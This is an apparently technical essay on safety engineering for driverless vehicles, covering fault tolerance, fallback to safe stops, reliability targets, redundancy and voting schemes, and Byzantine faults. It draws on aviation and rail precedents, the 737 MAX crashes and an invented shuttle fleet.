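# Fault tolerance, manual override and accident recorders for autonomous machines

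## What a machine must do when no human can step in

Autonomous machines, such as driverless taxis and shuttles, unattended metro trains and warehouse robots, work without a person steering them from moment to moment. They rely largely on three functions for safety. Fault tolerance keeps the machine running, or brings it to a safe stop, when part of it fails. Manual override lets a person stop the machine or take control of it. An event recorder stores data on board so that investigators can reconstruct an accident. Aviation and the railways developed all three, mostly for vehicles with a crew.

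Filip (2022), in *Synergies between road and rail transport*, divides safety into two components. Rule-based safety covers the hazards that designers foresaw and addressed with technical barriers and procedures. Managed safety comes from skilled people on the spot, who respond when something happens that nobody foresaw. Nuclear power relies mainly on rules, while sea fishing relies mainly on people. A metro on a sealed line can run without a driver because its designers can work through the hazards in advance, and Lille has had unattended trains since 1983. Designers cannot do this for an open road, so road safety depends partly on the driver's ability to improvise. Whatever replaces the driver must have that ability too, including the ability to respond safely where no rule exists.

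*Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, an opinion column in Communications of the ACM on what carmakers could learn from aviation, explains why keeping a person in reserve works badly on the road. Pilots repeatedly rehearse emergencies in simulators, in cockpits laid out for the purpose, and ordinary drivers don't. Emergencies are also so rare that a person busy with something else cannot stay ready to take over within a fraction of a second. If a person needs ten seconds to work out what is happening, a vehicle moving at 15 metres per second (54 km/h) covers 150 metres in that time. People can still help the machines discussed here, but mostly after the dangerous seconds have passed.

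### Faults, errors and failures

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, by Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, is the usual reference for the strict senses in which engineers use "failure", "error" and "fault". A failure is an event in which the service a system delivers departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's internal state that may lead to a failure. A fault is the cause of the error.

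Fault tolerance aims to keep errors from causing failures. Suppose a solder joint in a wheel-speed sensor has cracked. The crack is a fault, and it may lie dormant for months. When vibration opens the crack, the brake computer stores a speed of zero for a wheel that is turning, which is an error. If nothing catches the error, the anti-lock software treats the wheel as locked and releases its brake, and the vehicle stops too late. Only this last step is a failure of the vehicle. Many errors never get that far, because a good reading overwrites the bad one or a second sensor outvotes it.

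The chain also repeats at every level. When a component fails, its failure is a fault in the system that contains it, so "the sensor failed" and "the vehicle has a fault" can describe the same event. Anyone reading a supplier's failure figures needs to know which level the figures refer to.

The law uses nearly the same words, but its definition of failure is narrower. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which sets the EU's approval rules for driverless vehicles, defines a failure as the "termination of an intended behaviour" because of a fault. A distance sensor that keeps sending wrong distances has not failed under this definition, because it has not stopped working. The regulation covers that case with a wider term, "malfunctioning behaviour", which also includes unintended behaviour. Avižienis and colleagues also count it as a failure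 when a system meets its specification but the specification described the job badly. Driving software that runs exactly as written but classifies a person lying in the road as debris has failed in this sense.

### One brake fault in three vehicles

The right response to a fault depends on what the machine is doing at the time. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (Lala, 2019), conference slides by an engineer who designed fault-tolerant flight computers, defines three kinds of response. A fail-safe system can disengage and stop safely after a fault. A fail-operational system goes on providing every safety-critical function. Graceful degradation falls between the two, with the system carrying on at reduced function, for instance at a lower speed.

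On a train with air brakes, a pipe running the length of the train holds air under pressure, and each car has its own reservoir of compressed air. When the pressure in the pipe drops, a valve on each car sends reservoir air to the brake cylinder, which applies the brakes. The driver brakes by letting air out of the pipe. A burst hose or a parted coupling also lets air out, so the train stops. This is the classic fail-safe design, though it needs charged reservoirs, which slowly lose their air when a train is left standing without its compressor. Stopping is safe largely because of the signalling. As Filip points out, a train may move only when it has received authority to do so, and that authority reserves the path ahead of it. Other trains should therefore have no permission to enter the track where a train has stopped. Stopping is usually safe, but there are exceptions, such as a fire in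 a tunnel.

An airliner in cruise with the same leak shows no symptom, because it is not using its wheel brakes. The fault may stay latent, meaning unnoticed until someone tests the brakes or needs them. The railway remedy of applying the brakes when pressure falls would make the problem worse, since locked wheels can burst the tyres at touchdown. The aircraft also cannot stop in flight while someone works out what to do. Designers therefore provide redundancy, which is more than one means of performing the same function. For example, a second hydraulic supply can work the brakes if the first fails. Flight controls must meet a stricter requirement, because an aircraft needs them from take-off to landing.

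A road vehicle falls in between. Cars normally have two separate hydraulic brake circuits, so if one leaks, the other can still stop the car, but with less force. The stopping distance is v²/2a, where v is the speed and a the deceleration. From 15 metres per second at 4 metres per second squared, a vehicle stops in 28 metres and just under four seconds. With half the deceleration, it needs 56 metres and seven and a half seconds. But it then stands in a traffic lane, perhaps just past a bend, and no signal closes the road behind it. Filip notes that, in contrast to rail, a road driver may proceed unless something forbids it, so other vehicles can keep approaching the stopped one.

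Lala and the Communications of the ACM column therefore both call for a limited form of fail-operational design in road vehicles. No single fault may take away control, and what remains must work correctly for long enough to reach a safe place. This is less demanding than full fly-by-wire, in which computers carry the pilot's commands to the control surfaces for the whole flight. A closer precedent is the automatic landing equipment of the first jumbo jets, around 1970, which had to land an aircraft in zero visibility. According to Lala, that equipment needed very high reliability for only two or three minutes. Stopping a car safely can be harder, since a runway is a prepared place to stop and a busy street may not offer one.

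Avižienis and colleagues also distinguish fail-halt systems, which fail only by halting, from fail-safe systems, which fail only in ways that do minor harm. Railway practice tends to merge the two because halting a train is nearly always safe. A driving computer that stops producing output at 15 metres per second is fail-halt, but the vehicle keeps rolling uncontrolled unless something else stops it.

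### Who performs the fallback

A driverless vehicle can also encounter conditions its automation wasn't designed for, even when every part is working. The conditions it was designed for are called its operational design domain, and the manufacturer sets the limits. The EU regulation lists examples of conditions that the vehicle must recognise, such as rain, fog, time of day, road markings and geographical area. If a shuttle approved for dry weather encounters snow, it has to respond much as it would to a serious fault.

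That response, called the fallback, is what the machine or a person does when normal automatic operation can no longer continue. It ends in a minimal risk condition, which the EU regulation defines as a "stable and stopped state of the vehicle that reduces the risk of a crash". Engineers have argued over the term, and a post from the Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022) calls it ambiguous as the driving-level standard uses it. The word "minimal" can suggest that the remaining risk is small. Under proposed guidance on the new UN rules, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, the vehicle should come to a full stop with the parking brake on, but it may do so anywhere from the nearest parking spot to its current lane, and these places differ enormously in danger. The UN's own term, "mitigated risk condition", is arguably better because it implies only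 that the risk has been reduced.

The level of driving automation determines who performs the fallback. SAE International's *J3016_202104 Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) defines six levels, from 0 to 5, by the roles of the human user, the automation and the rest of the vehicle. Up to Level 2, a human drives with assistance. At Level 3, the automation performs the whole driving task, but a user must stay ready to take over when it asks or when the vehicle develops a relevant fault. According to Simmons Wavelength's *Level of Driving Automation*, a law firm's version of the SAE roles, this user also decides whether and how to reach a minimal risk condition. At Levels 4 and 5, the automation must be able to do that itself. Level 5 differs from Level 4 in having no restricted operating domain.

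Regulators do not fully rely on the user to take over at Level 3. China's mandatory standard, published in July 2026 and due to apply to new vehicle types from July 2027, requires a Level 3 system to stop the vehicle by itself if the user fails to take over, GlobalAutoRegs reports. Designers must therefore build an automatic stop even when there is a person in the driver's seat. At Level 4, the EU regulation allows a remote operator to request a stop or confirm a manoeuvre but forbids that operator to drive, so the system cannot rely on the operator to take over the driving.

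### Three requirements that lean on each other

The EU regulation briefly states all three requirements. The vehicle must diagnose its own faults, judge whether it can still drive, and stop if it cannot. Passengers must be able to request a stop. Whenever the automation is active, the vehicle must record specified occurrences, including failures, collisions, remote operators' inputs, and the start and end of an emergency stop.

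The UN rules take the same approach, including on the data recorder. A UN forum approved them in June 2026, but UN Regulation No. 185 will remain a draft until the end of January 2027 at the earliest. Under the United Nations (2026) notice of 30 July, governments have six months to object, and the draft becomes a regulation unless more than one-fifth of them do. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) had reported that the rules were expected to take effect about a month after approval.

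Each requirement grew out of a specific problem. George Westinghouse patented the automatic air brake in 1872, after his earlier design, which needed air pressure to brake, had left trains with no air brakes when a hose broke. Redundant flight controls took shape a century later. In the 1970s NASA wanted airliners that would save fuel by being aerodynamically unstable, and only a computer could keep them steady. According to the Communications of the ACM column, the Federal Aviation Administration first proposed that the control system be as reliable as the wings, meaning that it should never fail. Engineers could not design to that standard, so a one-page memo of May 1974 replaced it with a failure rate, under which the loss of all control channels on one flight should be "extremely improbable". Two competing fault-tolerant computers followed within the decade, and their architectures still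 influence fly-by-wire aircraft.

The recorder came from David Warren, a scientist at Australia's Aeronautical Research Laboratories who helped investigate the unexplained crashes of the Comet, the first jet airliner. Others had already recorded flight data, but in 1954 Warren proposed recording the crew's speech as well. Later that decade he built a prototype that stored voices and instrument readings together.

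Fault tolerance, manual override and accident recorders depend on one another, so a specification that treats them separately will leave gaps. Under the EU rules, a passenger's stop request tells the automation to make a controlled stop rather than cutting the power. The button therefore won't work if the fault that frightened the passenger has also disabled the computer that performs the stop. Fault tolerance needs records because a shuttle that switches to its second brake circuit may feel normal to everyone aboard. Unless a log reaches a mechanic, the shuttle will start its next trip with no backup. The recorder must keep its data through a power loss, since that loss may have caused the crash. It must also record human interventions so that investigators can tell whether the software or a passenger triggered a stop. Manual controls add a risk of their own, because people can press them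 by mistake or for fun.

The two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019 are the best-known case of a design relying on manual override to make up for poor fault tolerance. Lala's slides describe an automatic function called MCAS, which pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the aircraft was climbing too steeply into the airflow. The aircraft had two such sensors, but MCAS used only one per flight. When that sensor gave false readings, MCAS pushed the nose down repeatedly, with five-second pauses. Trained pilots had cutout switches within reach, but the crashes still killed 346 people. Investigators could connect the false readings to the aircraft's movements because the flight recorders had preserved both. Boeing's revised software compares both sensors. A driverless shuttle with the same weakness would carry passengers but no trained operator to override the fault.

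### The shuttle fleet

The running example is an invented fleet of 1,000 driverless shuttles that carry passengers on public streets within a fixed part of one city, among ordinary traffic, at up to 15 metres per second. They have no driver's seat and no staff on board. A mobile network links them to an operations centre, whose staff can send a shuttle advice or a request to stop but do not drive it. After a breakdown, a technician standing beside a shuttle can move it at walking pace; the EU regulation caps such manual driving at 6 km/h.

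Such a fleet would fit current law. The EU regulation covers passenger vehicles in a predefined area. They can enter the market under a small-series scheme, and the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) gives its limit as 1,500 registrations of a vehicle type per year, so the operator could register the whole fleet at once. The UN draft would also cover the fleet, since GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) lists passenger vehicles of every size class, from cars to large buses, within its scope.

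Each shuttle runs 4,000 hours a year, or roughly eleven hours a day. Together the shuttles run four million hours a year and would cover 216 million kilometres if they never slowed down. A fault that affects a shuttle once in a million hours will therefore occur about four times a year somewhere in the fleet. Quite possibly, passengers will be aboard and no one at the operations centre will have noticed the fault yet.

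## Setting how often the machine may fail

The shuttle fleet could tolerate losing air conditioning four times a year, but not losing its brakes that often. Whoever specifies the shuttle therefore needs a permitted rate for each kind of failure, based on the harm it can do, before choosing hardware.

Airliner designers work this out in a set order, described in the US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance on aircraft systems, *AC 25.1309-1B*. They list the aircraft's functions, ask how each could fail, and classify the consequences. The class sets the highest acceptable rate for each failure. They then check whether a proposed design meets that rate by using a fault tree, a diagram of the component failures that could combine to cause the hazard. The first step concerns functions rather than parts, so it can start before a design exists. For the shuttle's brakes, the list of failures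 would include no braking when needed, weak braking, and a sudden full stop with a lorry close behind, which may well belong in different classes.

The table gives the FAA's classes and the highest rate it allows for each. The last column applies that rate to the shuttle fleet's four million hours a year.

| Class | Effect on people other than the flight crew | Highest average rate per flight hour | Events a year in the shuttle fleet |
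|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Physical discomfort | 10⁻³ | 4,000 |
| Major | Physical distress, possibly injuries | 10⁻⁵ | 40 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a small number | 10⁻⁷ | 0.4 |
| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 10⁻⁹ | 0.004 |

These classes don't transfer directly to a street. A shuttle fault that kills one pedestrian would count only as hazardous, and the rate limit applies to each failure condition separately. Ten such conditions, each occurring at the maximum allowed rate, could kill four people a year. The Communications of the ACM column gives a US road death rate of about 5 × 10⁻⁷ per vehicle-hour, or two deaths a year over the same number of hours. The top class for a road vehicle therefore has to include faults that kill only one person.

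### Where one in a billion comes from

British regulators worked out the limit on catastrophic failures for Concorde in the 1960s. According to the FAA, they put severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and attributed roughly a tenth to aircraft systems, which gave a limit of 10⁻⁷ per hour for all system failures together. Analysing every hazard to calculate the total was impractical, so they assumed that an aircraft had at most a hundred catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share, 10⁻⁹ per hour.

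So the famous figure applies to one failure condition, not to the whole aircraft. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, note that the requirement also excludes software faults, which is a large omission for a shuttle driven by a program. The FAA instead handles mistakes in requirements and code through "development assurance", which means planned checks on the development work that get stricter as the possible harm grows.

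The same arithmetic works for the shuttle. The EU regulation on driverless vehicles gives an indicative limit of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation. Suppose the specifier reserves a tenth of that for equipment failures and leaves the rest for bad decisions by working software and crashes caused by other road users. If ten equipment hazards can kill, each gets 10⁻⁹ deaths per hour. Both shares are guesses, as the British ones were, and the specifier should revise them as evidence accumulates.

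The next step divides each hazard's allowance among the parts that can cause it. The shuttle loses its brakes if sensing, computing, power or actuation fails, so the four rates add up:

- sensing: 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour
- computing: 4 × 10⁻¹⁰
- power: 1 × 10⁻¹⁰
- actuation: 2 × 10⁻¹⁰

A computer that fails once in a million hours would fail 2,500 times as often as the target allows. No ordinary single computer comes close to meeting that target, so the designer must use redundancy.

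### No single fault, and few hidden ones

Section 25.1309, the US rule on airliner systems, requires that a catastrophic failure condition be extremely improbable and that it not result from a single failure. Designers have to assume that any one component can fail on any flight, however low its calculated failure rate. This protects passengers if an analyst overestimates a component's reliability, even a thousandfold, because that component's failure alone must not cause a catastrophe.

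The current text comes from the FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024), which took effect in September 2024. Until then, the FAA could certify an aircraft in which a latent fault and one further failure could together cause a catastrophe. Designers must now eliminate such latent faults where practical and otherwise shorten the time they can stay hidden. Stricter limits apply where just two failures can cause a catastrophe and either could stay latent for more than one flight. In those cases, the designer must show that adding fault tolerance is impractical. With the latent fault present, the remaining risk must be no more than about 10⁻⁵ per hour. The latent faults that could combine with any one active failure must also have a total probability of no more than one in a thousand.

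An example in the FAA guidance shows the effect of the last limit. One component fails at a rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour, and flights last 2.5 hours. Its backup fails silently at 4 × 10⁻⁶ per hour and is checked by mechanics every 1,000 hours, so the chance that the backup has already failed reaches 4 in 1,000. The probability that both are down on the same flight is 10⁻⁹, or 4 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour. This pair meets the old target but fails the new limit on latent faults. Checking the backup every 250 hours would bring it within the limit. A shuttle runs for 250 hours in about three weeks, and an automatic test each morning would make an undetected failure much less likely.

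### Integrity levels and the missing driver

Other industries sort safety functions into levels. IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, has four safety integrity levels (SILs). For a function in continuous use, SIL 1 allows between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures per hour, and each higher level is ten times stricter, so SIL 4 allows between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁸. The level also determines which development methods the standard recommends, because hardware failure rates are a poor measure of design mistakes.

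European railway signalling standards use the same bands. European rail law also has design targets similar to aviation's. The target is 10⁻⁹ per operating hour where a failure can lead directly to an accident with many victims, and 10⁻⁷ where it typically affects very few people but kills at least one. Some customers have asked for even lower rates; Littlewood and Strigini mention a processor for urban trains with a requirement of 10⁻¹² per hour. The targets in rail law suit a driverless vehicle fairly well, since "directly" means that no other barrier, such as an alert driver, would prevent the accident.

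Under the car industry's standard, ISO 26262, engineers instead rate each hazard for severity, for how often the vehicle is in a situation where the hazard could cause harm, and for controllability, which is how readily the people involved can avoid the harm. The three ratings determine an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL) from A to D, with D the strictest. The Communications of the ACM column criticizes the standard for avoiding numerical safety requirements, particularly for deaths. The standard does suggest targets for random hardware failures, about 10⁻⁸ per hour at ASIL D and 10⁻⁷ at B and C, but these aren't accident rates.

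For a potentially fatal hazard in an everyday driving situation, controllability alone moves the result across almost the whole scale:

| Can the driver prevent the harm? | Rating |
|---|---|
| Practically always | No ASIL |
| At least 99% of drivers can | ASIL B |
| At least 90% can | ASIL C |
| Fewer than 90% can | ASIL D |

If a fault in a steering motor pulls a car gently to one side, nearly every driver can hold the wheel against it, so the fault rates ASIL B. The same fault in the shuttle, which has no steering wheel, rates ASIL D, with a hardware target ten times stricter. The difference can be even larger. If a car's lane-keeping aid switches itself off, the driver keeps steering and the loss may need no ASIL, whereas losing the equivalent function leaves the shuttle with nothing steering it.

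When a part comes with an ASIL B certificate, a buyer should therefore ask what controllability the supplier assumed. The specifier may still be able to claim some controllability, because the standard also counts the reactions of people outside the vehicle, such as a pedestrian who steps back. That claim would need evidence that these people can react in time.

### The 737 MAX and the pilot who would respond at once

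Aviation gives credit for human control too. Under current FAA guidance, designers who rely on a crew response must verify that the aircraft provides a warning, that the crew will recognise it, and that they can reasonably be expected to act in time. The FAA doesn't consider it feasible to put a probability on crew error. If the response passes these checks, the analysis treats it as successful. The credit is all or nothing, so the analysis will understate the risk if crews don't respond as assumed.

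Boeing's assumption about the 737 MAX was wrong. The aircraft's larger engines tended to push its nose up at high angles of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air). Boeing added MCAS, an automatic nose-down function, to counter this, and later extended it to lower speeds. Each time MCAS activated, it could move the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, for about nine seconds. It relied on one angle-of-attack sensor, which Lala calls a single point of failure.

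*Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), by the US accident investigator, the NTSB, examines Boeing's reasoning. Boeing had rated an unintended MCAS activation in normal flight as "major", even if it moved the stabiliser as far as MCAS could. It assumed that pilots would notice the trim wheel turning, the heavier controls or the changing flight path, and take "immediate action" to relieve the force on the controls. If the movement continued, they would follow the procedure for a runaway stabiliser, which included switching off the electric trim. The NTSB report doesn't give a response time in seconds, but a US House committee reported in 2020 that the working assumption was four seconds. The committee also reported that one Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds in a simulator, with a result the pilot considered catastrophic.

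Boeing also tested the pilots' response under conditions that were too easy. Its engineers moved the stabiliser in a simulator as MCAS would, but they didn't simulate the sensor failure that could set MCAS off. On the real flights, that failure also triggered the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, as well as warnings that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed.

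Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, killing 189 people. Its left angle-of-attack sensor read about 20 degrees higher than the right. Another crew had faced the same fault on the aircraft's previous flight. After the automatic trim had activated several times, that captain turned off the electric trim with the cutout switches, turned it back on, saw the problem return and switched it off again for the rest of the flight. The crew of flight 610 never used the cutout switches. They countered more than 20 activations in six minutes with the trim switches on their control wheels, but didn't fully counter the last few.

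Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019, killing 157. Shortly after take-off its left sensor jumped to 74.5 degrees, 59 degrees above the right. The crew discussed the cutout switches and apparently used them after MCAS activated a second time. But the aircraft was still trimmed nose-down, so they had to keep pulling on the controls. The recorded data suggest that the switches were no longer in the cutout position about half a minute before impact, when MCAS pushed the nose down again.

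None of the three crews responded as Boeing had assumed. The NTSB concluded that Boeing's assumptions did not adequately account for how several simultaneous alerts would affect the pilots. It recommended that Boeing and other manufacturers reassess such assumptions with every accompanying alert included, and that the FAA develop better methods for checking them. The NTSB worked from preliminary accident reports and stressed in its announcement that it was not analysing the pilots' actions.

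Boeing assumed that the pilots would respond usefully, which allowed a "major" rating. That rating permits a far higher failure rate than a catastrophic one, and aviation's ban on single-failure causes applies only to catastrophic conditions. Without that assumption, the rating should have been catastrophic and a design with one sensor would have been unacceptable. The shuttle has no trained operator, so each hazard needs to be rated as if nobody will respond.

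### What testing can show

A target is useful only if someone can check whether the machine meets it. If failures occur at a constant rate λ, the chance of seeing none in T hours is e^(−λT). To claim with 95% confidence that the true rate is below λ, the test has to run without failure until that chance falls to 5%, so T = ln(20)/λ, or about 3/λ. For a rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour, that means 30 million hours, or 7.5 years with the whole fleet running. For 10⁻⁹, the same fleet would need 750 years. A single failure during the test raises the multiplier from 3 to about 4.7, which turns 7.5 years into nearly 12. The result applies only to the version tested, in conditions like those of the test, and driving software changes often.

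Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar result by Bayesian reasoning, which combines prior belief with test results. An observer with no prior knowledge who has seen t hours without failure can give only even odds on another t hours. Even odds of surviving a billion hours therefore require a billion hours of running without failure. Prior belief can make up for less testing, but the conclusion then depends almost entirely on that belief. An observer who tests for only a thousand hours essentially has to believe beforehand that the median time to failure is a million hours in order to believe it afterward.

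Testing many copies at once doesn't shorten the test enough. Butler and Finelli (1991), in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. With 10,000 copies on test, the first failure would take an average of 114 years to appear. They reached the same general conclusion in their 1993 paper, *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*.

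Finding and fixing faults during testing does not solve the problem either, because the frequent faults tend to be found first and the rare ones remain. In one command and control system that Littlewood and Strigini analysed, total testing time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th and the 130th failure, while the estimated mean time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Butler and Finelli extrapolated the debugging record of a small experimental program to a rate of 10⁻⁹ failures per hour. Finding the last fault that must be fixed to reach that rate would take 42 years, even if tests ran a thousand times faster than normal operation and the program received only one input a minute in service.

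Other evidence is of limited help. If a development method has produced ten successes in ten projects, Littlewood and Strigini's formula for an observer with no prior knowledge gives the eleventh an 11 in 12 chance of success, which is very weak support for a claim about one in a billion. Mathematical proof can rule out whole classes of programming error and has advanced greatly since 1993, but a proof applies to a formal description of the system and its surroundings, and nobody has a complete formal description of what a pedestrian looks like to a camera. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for software at SIL 4 while recognising that such testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

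The very low targets are still useful. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour gives about a one-in-ten chance of a single failure among 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, which is a reasonable goal. The shuttle fleet would face about the same odds. But a supplier who claims such a rate has calculated it from the failure rates of parts and assumptions about how independently the parts fail. The buyer has to examine the calculation, because no test report can confirm the result.

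### The aviation figure or the human driver

Engineers disagree about how safe the whole vehicle should be. The Communications of the ACM column argues for a standard close to aviation's. If automated vehicles only matched human drivers, they would kill about 36,500 people a year in the United States, and a system 100 times safer would still kill 365. Lala considers it simplistic to argue that fewer deaths overall settle the matter, because the machines may kill people who would otherwise have lived. Both also cite the public reaction after an Uber test vehicle killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona.

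The opposing argument is that waiting also leads to deaths. In *The Enemy of Good* (2017), a RAND Corporation study, Kalra and Groves modelled the choice and found that introducing automated cars when they are 10% safer than the average driver would, in most scenarios, save more lives than waiting until they are nearly perfect. The finding depends partly on the cars improving through use and on the public not turning against them after early deaths.

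The two sides are closer than they appear. The column compares aviation's 10⁻⁹ with the American road figure of 5 × 10⁻⁷, but the aviation figure covers a single failure condition, while the road figure covers deaths from all causes. Aviation's original allowance for all system failures together was 10⁻⁷, a fifth of the road figure. The EU regulation suggests the same 10⁻⁷ for deaths in driverless vehicles.

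A standard based on human drivers has the advantage that a fleet can test it in service. Six million hours without a death, or a year and a half of service, would show with 95% confidence that the shuttles' death rate is below the American average. But that average is a lenient benchmark because it includes drunk drivers and fast rural roads, whereas the shuttles stay below 54 km/h in one city and would often replace a professional bus driver. A fairer comparison would use careful drivers on the same streets. Their death rate is lower, so it would take longer to show that the shuttles are safer.

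The better course is to set a maximum death rate for the whole vehicle by comparison with good human driving, then divide it into much lower rates for individual equipment failures, as aviation does. With a maximum of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour, the operator would need seven and a half years without a death before the fleet's record could confirm that it met this limit, so the decision to carry passengers has to be based on other evidence.

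## Building redundancy that survives shared faults

A single computer fails far more often than the shuttle's target of 4 × 10⁻¹⁰ computing failures per hour. Adding computers can meet the target, but only if they rarely fail at the same time. The designer has to decide how to connect them and how to keep one cause from disabling them all.

### Four ways to connect the computers

In a self-checking pair, two computers receive the same inputs and do the same calculation, and a comparator passes the result on only if they agree. If they differ, the pair stops sending output because it cannot tell which computer is wrong, so a system with only one pair stops. *Failure-Tolerant Avionics for Crewed Space Systems* (Hodson, Loveless and colleagues, 2024), NASA's advice to spacecraft designers, explains that the pair gains integrity, meaning that its output is either correct or recognisably wrong,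 but loses availability, because a failure of either computer stops the pair's output. If each computer fails once in a million hours, the pair will stop about twice in a million hours. In return, wrong outputs become extremely rare, and Hodson and colleagues give an accepted rate of around 10⁻¹² per hour for true self-checking hardware.

Two-out-of-three voting adds a third computer, and a voter passes on whatever at least two of them produce. The machine keeps running through the first fault without a pause. If the system then removes the faulty computer, the other two can run as a self-checking pair, so a second fault stops the machine. For quantities such as a steering angle, where healthy computers differ slightly, the voter can take the middle of the three values. A single faulty computer then cannot push the result outside the range of the two healthy ones. The voter must not become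 a single point of failure, so designers often duplicate it or have several actuators drive the same part, so that the healthy ones overpower one that receives a faulty command.

In a primary-standby system, one computer is in control and a second takes over when something detects that the first has failed. Engineers typically assume that self-tests and watchdog timers, which raise an alarm when a computer stops sending a regular signal, catch fewer than half of all failures. For example, a primary that keeps sending plausible but wrong steering angles may never trigger the standby. Hodson and colleagues compare two models of such a system, and the one that assumes perfect detection predicts 62% higher reliability over a year than the one that allows for missed failures.

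In a command-and-monitor arrangement, one computer drives the actuator while another calculates what the command should be. If their commands differ by too much for too long, the monitor disconnects the command computer. That function then stops unless another pair of computers is ready to take over. The monitor can run a different, simpler program, which also makes the arrangement useful for supervising learned driving software.

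Designers often combine these arrangements. Lala's slides list three designs for the automatic landing equipment of the first jumbo jets. The Boeing 747 had three computers, the Lockheed L-1011 had two self-checking pairs, and the DC-10 had two channels, each with two computers that disconnected after a fault. With two self-checking pairs, the first fault stops one pair's output and the other pair keeps working.

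### What voting gains and shared faults take back

Let R be the probability that one computer works throughout a given period. All three work with probability R³. Exactly two work with probability 3R²(1 − R), since any of the three could be the one that fails. Two-out-of-three voting succeeds in both cases, so its reliability is

R³ + 3R²(1 − R) = 3R² − 2R³.

With R = 0.99, one computer fails with probability 0.01, while the voting system fails with probability 0.0003. That is a 34-fold improvement.

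Suppose that 5% of each computer's failures come from causes that disable all three together, such as a power surge or a mistake in their common software. These shared causes contribute 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.0005 to the probability of system failure. Independent failures, with probability 0.0095 per computer, add about 0.00027 after voting. The total is nearly 0.0008, about two-thirds of it from shared causes. That proportion rises as the computers become more reliable. If each failed with probability 0.001 and the shared fraction stayed at 5%, shared causes would account for 95% of system failures.

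If each of the shuttle's computers fails once in a million hours and a check each morning confirms that all three work, independent double failures during an eleven-hour day contribute about 3 × 10⁻¹¹ per hour, well within the budget. If 5% of computer failures have a shared cause, they contribute 5 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, 125 times the whole budget. The shuttle meets its target only if shared causes account for less than 0.04% of computer failures, or one in 2,500.

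The morning check matters because voting loses its advantage over time. If each computer has a constant failure rate λ and is never repaired, the mean time to failure is 5/(6λ) for three voting computers and 1/λ for one. The trio fails sooner on average because it stops working once any two of its computers have failed. Voting therefore suits short periods of service that begin with every computer working.

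To find shared causes, Hodson and colleagues divide a system into fault containment regions, each covering everything that one fault could affect. Computers that share a power supply, clock or circuit board belong to the same region, and any number of failures inside it counts as one. To tolerate f failures, the designer must spread a function over at least f + 1 regions. The betterembsw blog post *Safety Critical Systems Can't Have Single Points of Failure* gives examples of shared faults, such as two aircraft engines fed by one fuel pump. It also cites a Siemens study of electronic throttles in cars. The throttle sent two position signals, but a single converter inside the processor read both, so one fault there could corrupt both signals.

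Hodson and colleagues warn that separate regions can fail together if they run common software, use parts from the same design or production process, or have equipment installed in the same space. For example, two shuttle computers with separate power supplies would both fail if they sat under the same floor panel and water got in.

### When one unit sends conflicting data

Voting also depends on the healthy computers working from the same data. A faulty unit can prevent this by sending different values to different receivers, which engineers call a Byzantine or asymmetric failure. Ordinary faults can cause this. A weak transmitter may produce a voltage halfway between 0 and 1, which one receiver reads as 0 and another as 1. A message may also arrive so close to a deadline that one computer accepts it and another discards it.

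Suppose computer A reads a distance sensor and passes the result to B and C, but A is faulty and sends "obstacle" to B and "clear" to C. B and C then exchange what they received. C now has "clear" from A and B's report that A sent "obstacle". C would have the same messages if A were healthy and B were faulty, and in that case it should use A's value. C cannot tell the two cases apart, so it has to use "clear" in both. By the same reasoning, B uses "obstacle". The two healthy computers then act on different data, one braking and the other not, and a voter may remove one of them instead of A.

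A fourth computer, D, solves this. B, C and D each receive one value directly from A and two relayed by the others. If A is faulty, the others relay its messages correctly, so all three hold the same set of values and reach the same majority. If B is faulty, C and D each receive A's true value twice, which outvotes the one wrong value from B. Lamport, Shostak and Pease proved in *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (1982) that, if messages are unsigned, a system needs at least 3f + 1 units to tolerate f faulty ones. With only 3f units, the argument about A, B and C applies to three groups of f units each.

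With digital signatures, three computers are enough to agree despite one fault. If A signs its messages and no other unit can forge the signature, B can show C exactly what A sent, and both can see that A has signed two conflicting values. Another way to save money is to use a simple relay unit with its own power supply, instead of a full computer, as the fourth participant in the exchange.

These numbers apply to agreeing on inputs. If all the computers already have identical inputs, three are enough to outvote one wrong output. A supplier who offers "triple redundancy" should therefore explain how the three computers get the same sensor data.

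### An airliner, an Airbus pair and a railway

The Boeing 777 has three primary flight computers, each containing three processing lanes. The lanes use processors from three makers, and Boeing compiled the source code with different compilers. In each computer, one lane issues commands while the others monitor it or stand by. The three computers also compare their commands and use the middle value. The aircraft keeps full flight control after losing a lane or a whole computer. If all three computers fail, the pilots have a simpler direct path to the control surfaces.

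All nine lanes run programs compiled from the same source code. Boeing originally planned to have three separate teams write the software. According to Y. C. Yeh, a Boeing engineer who described the design in conference papers, the teams had to ask so many questions about the requirements that Boeing no longer regarded them as independent. It chose instead to concentrate on checking one version thoroughly.

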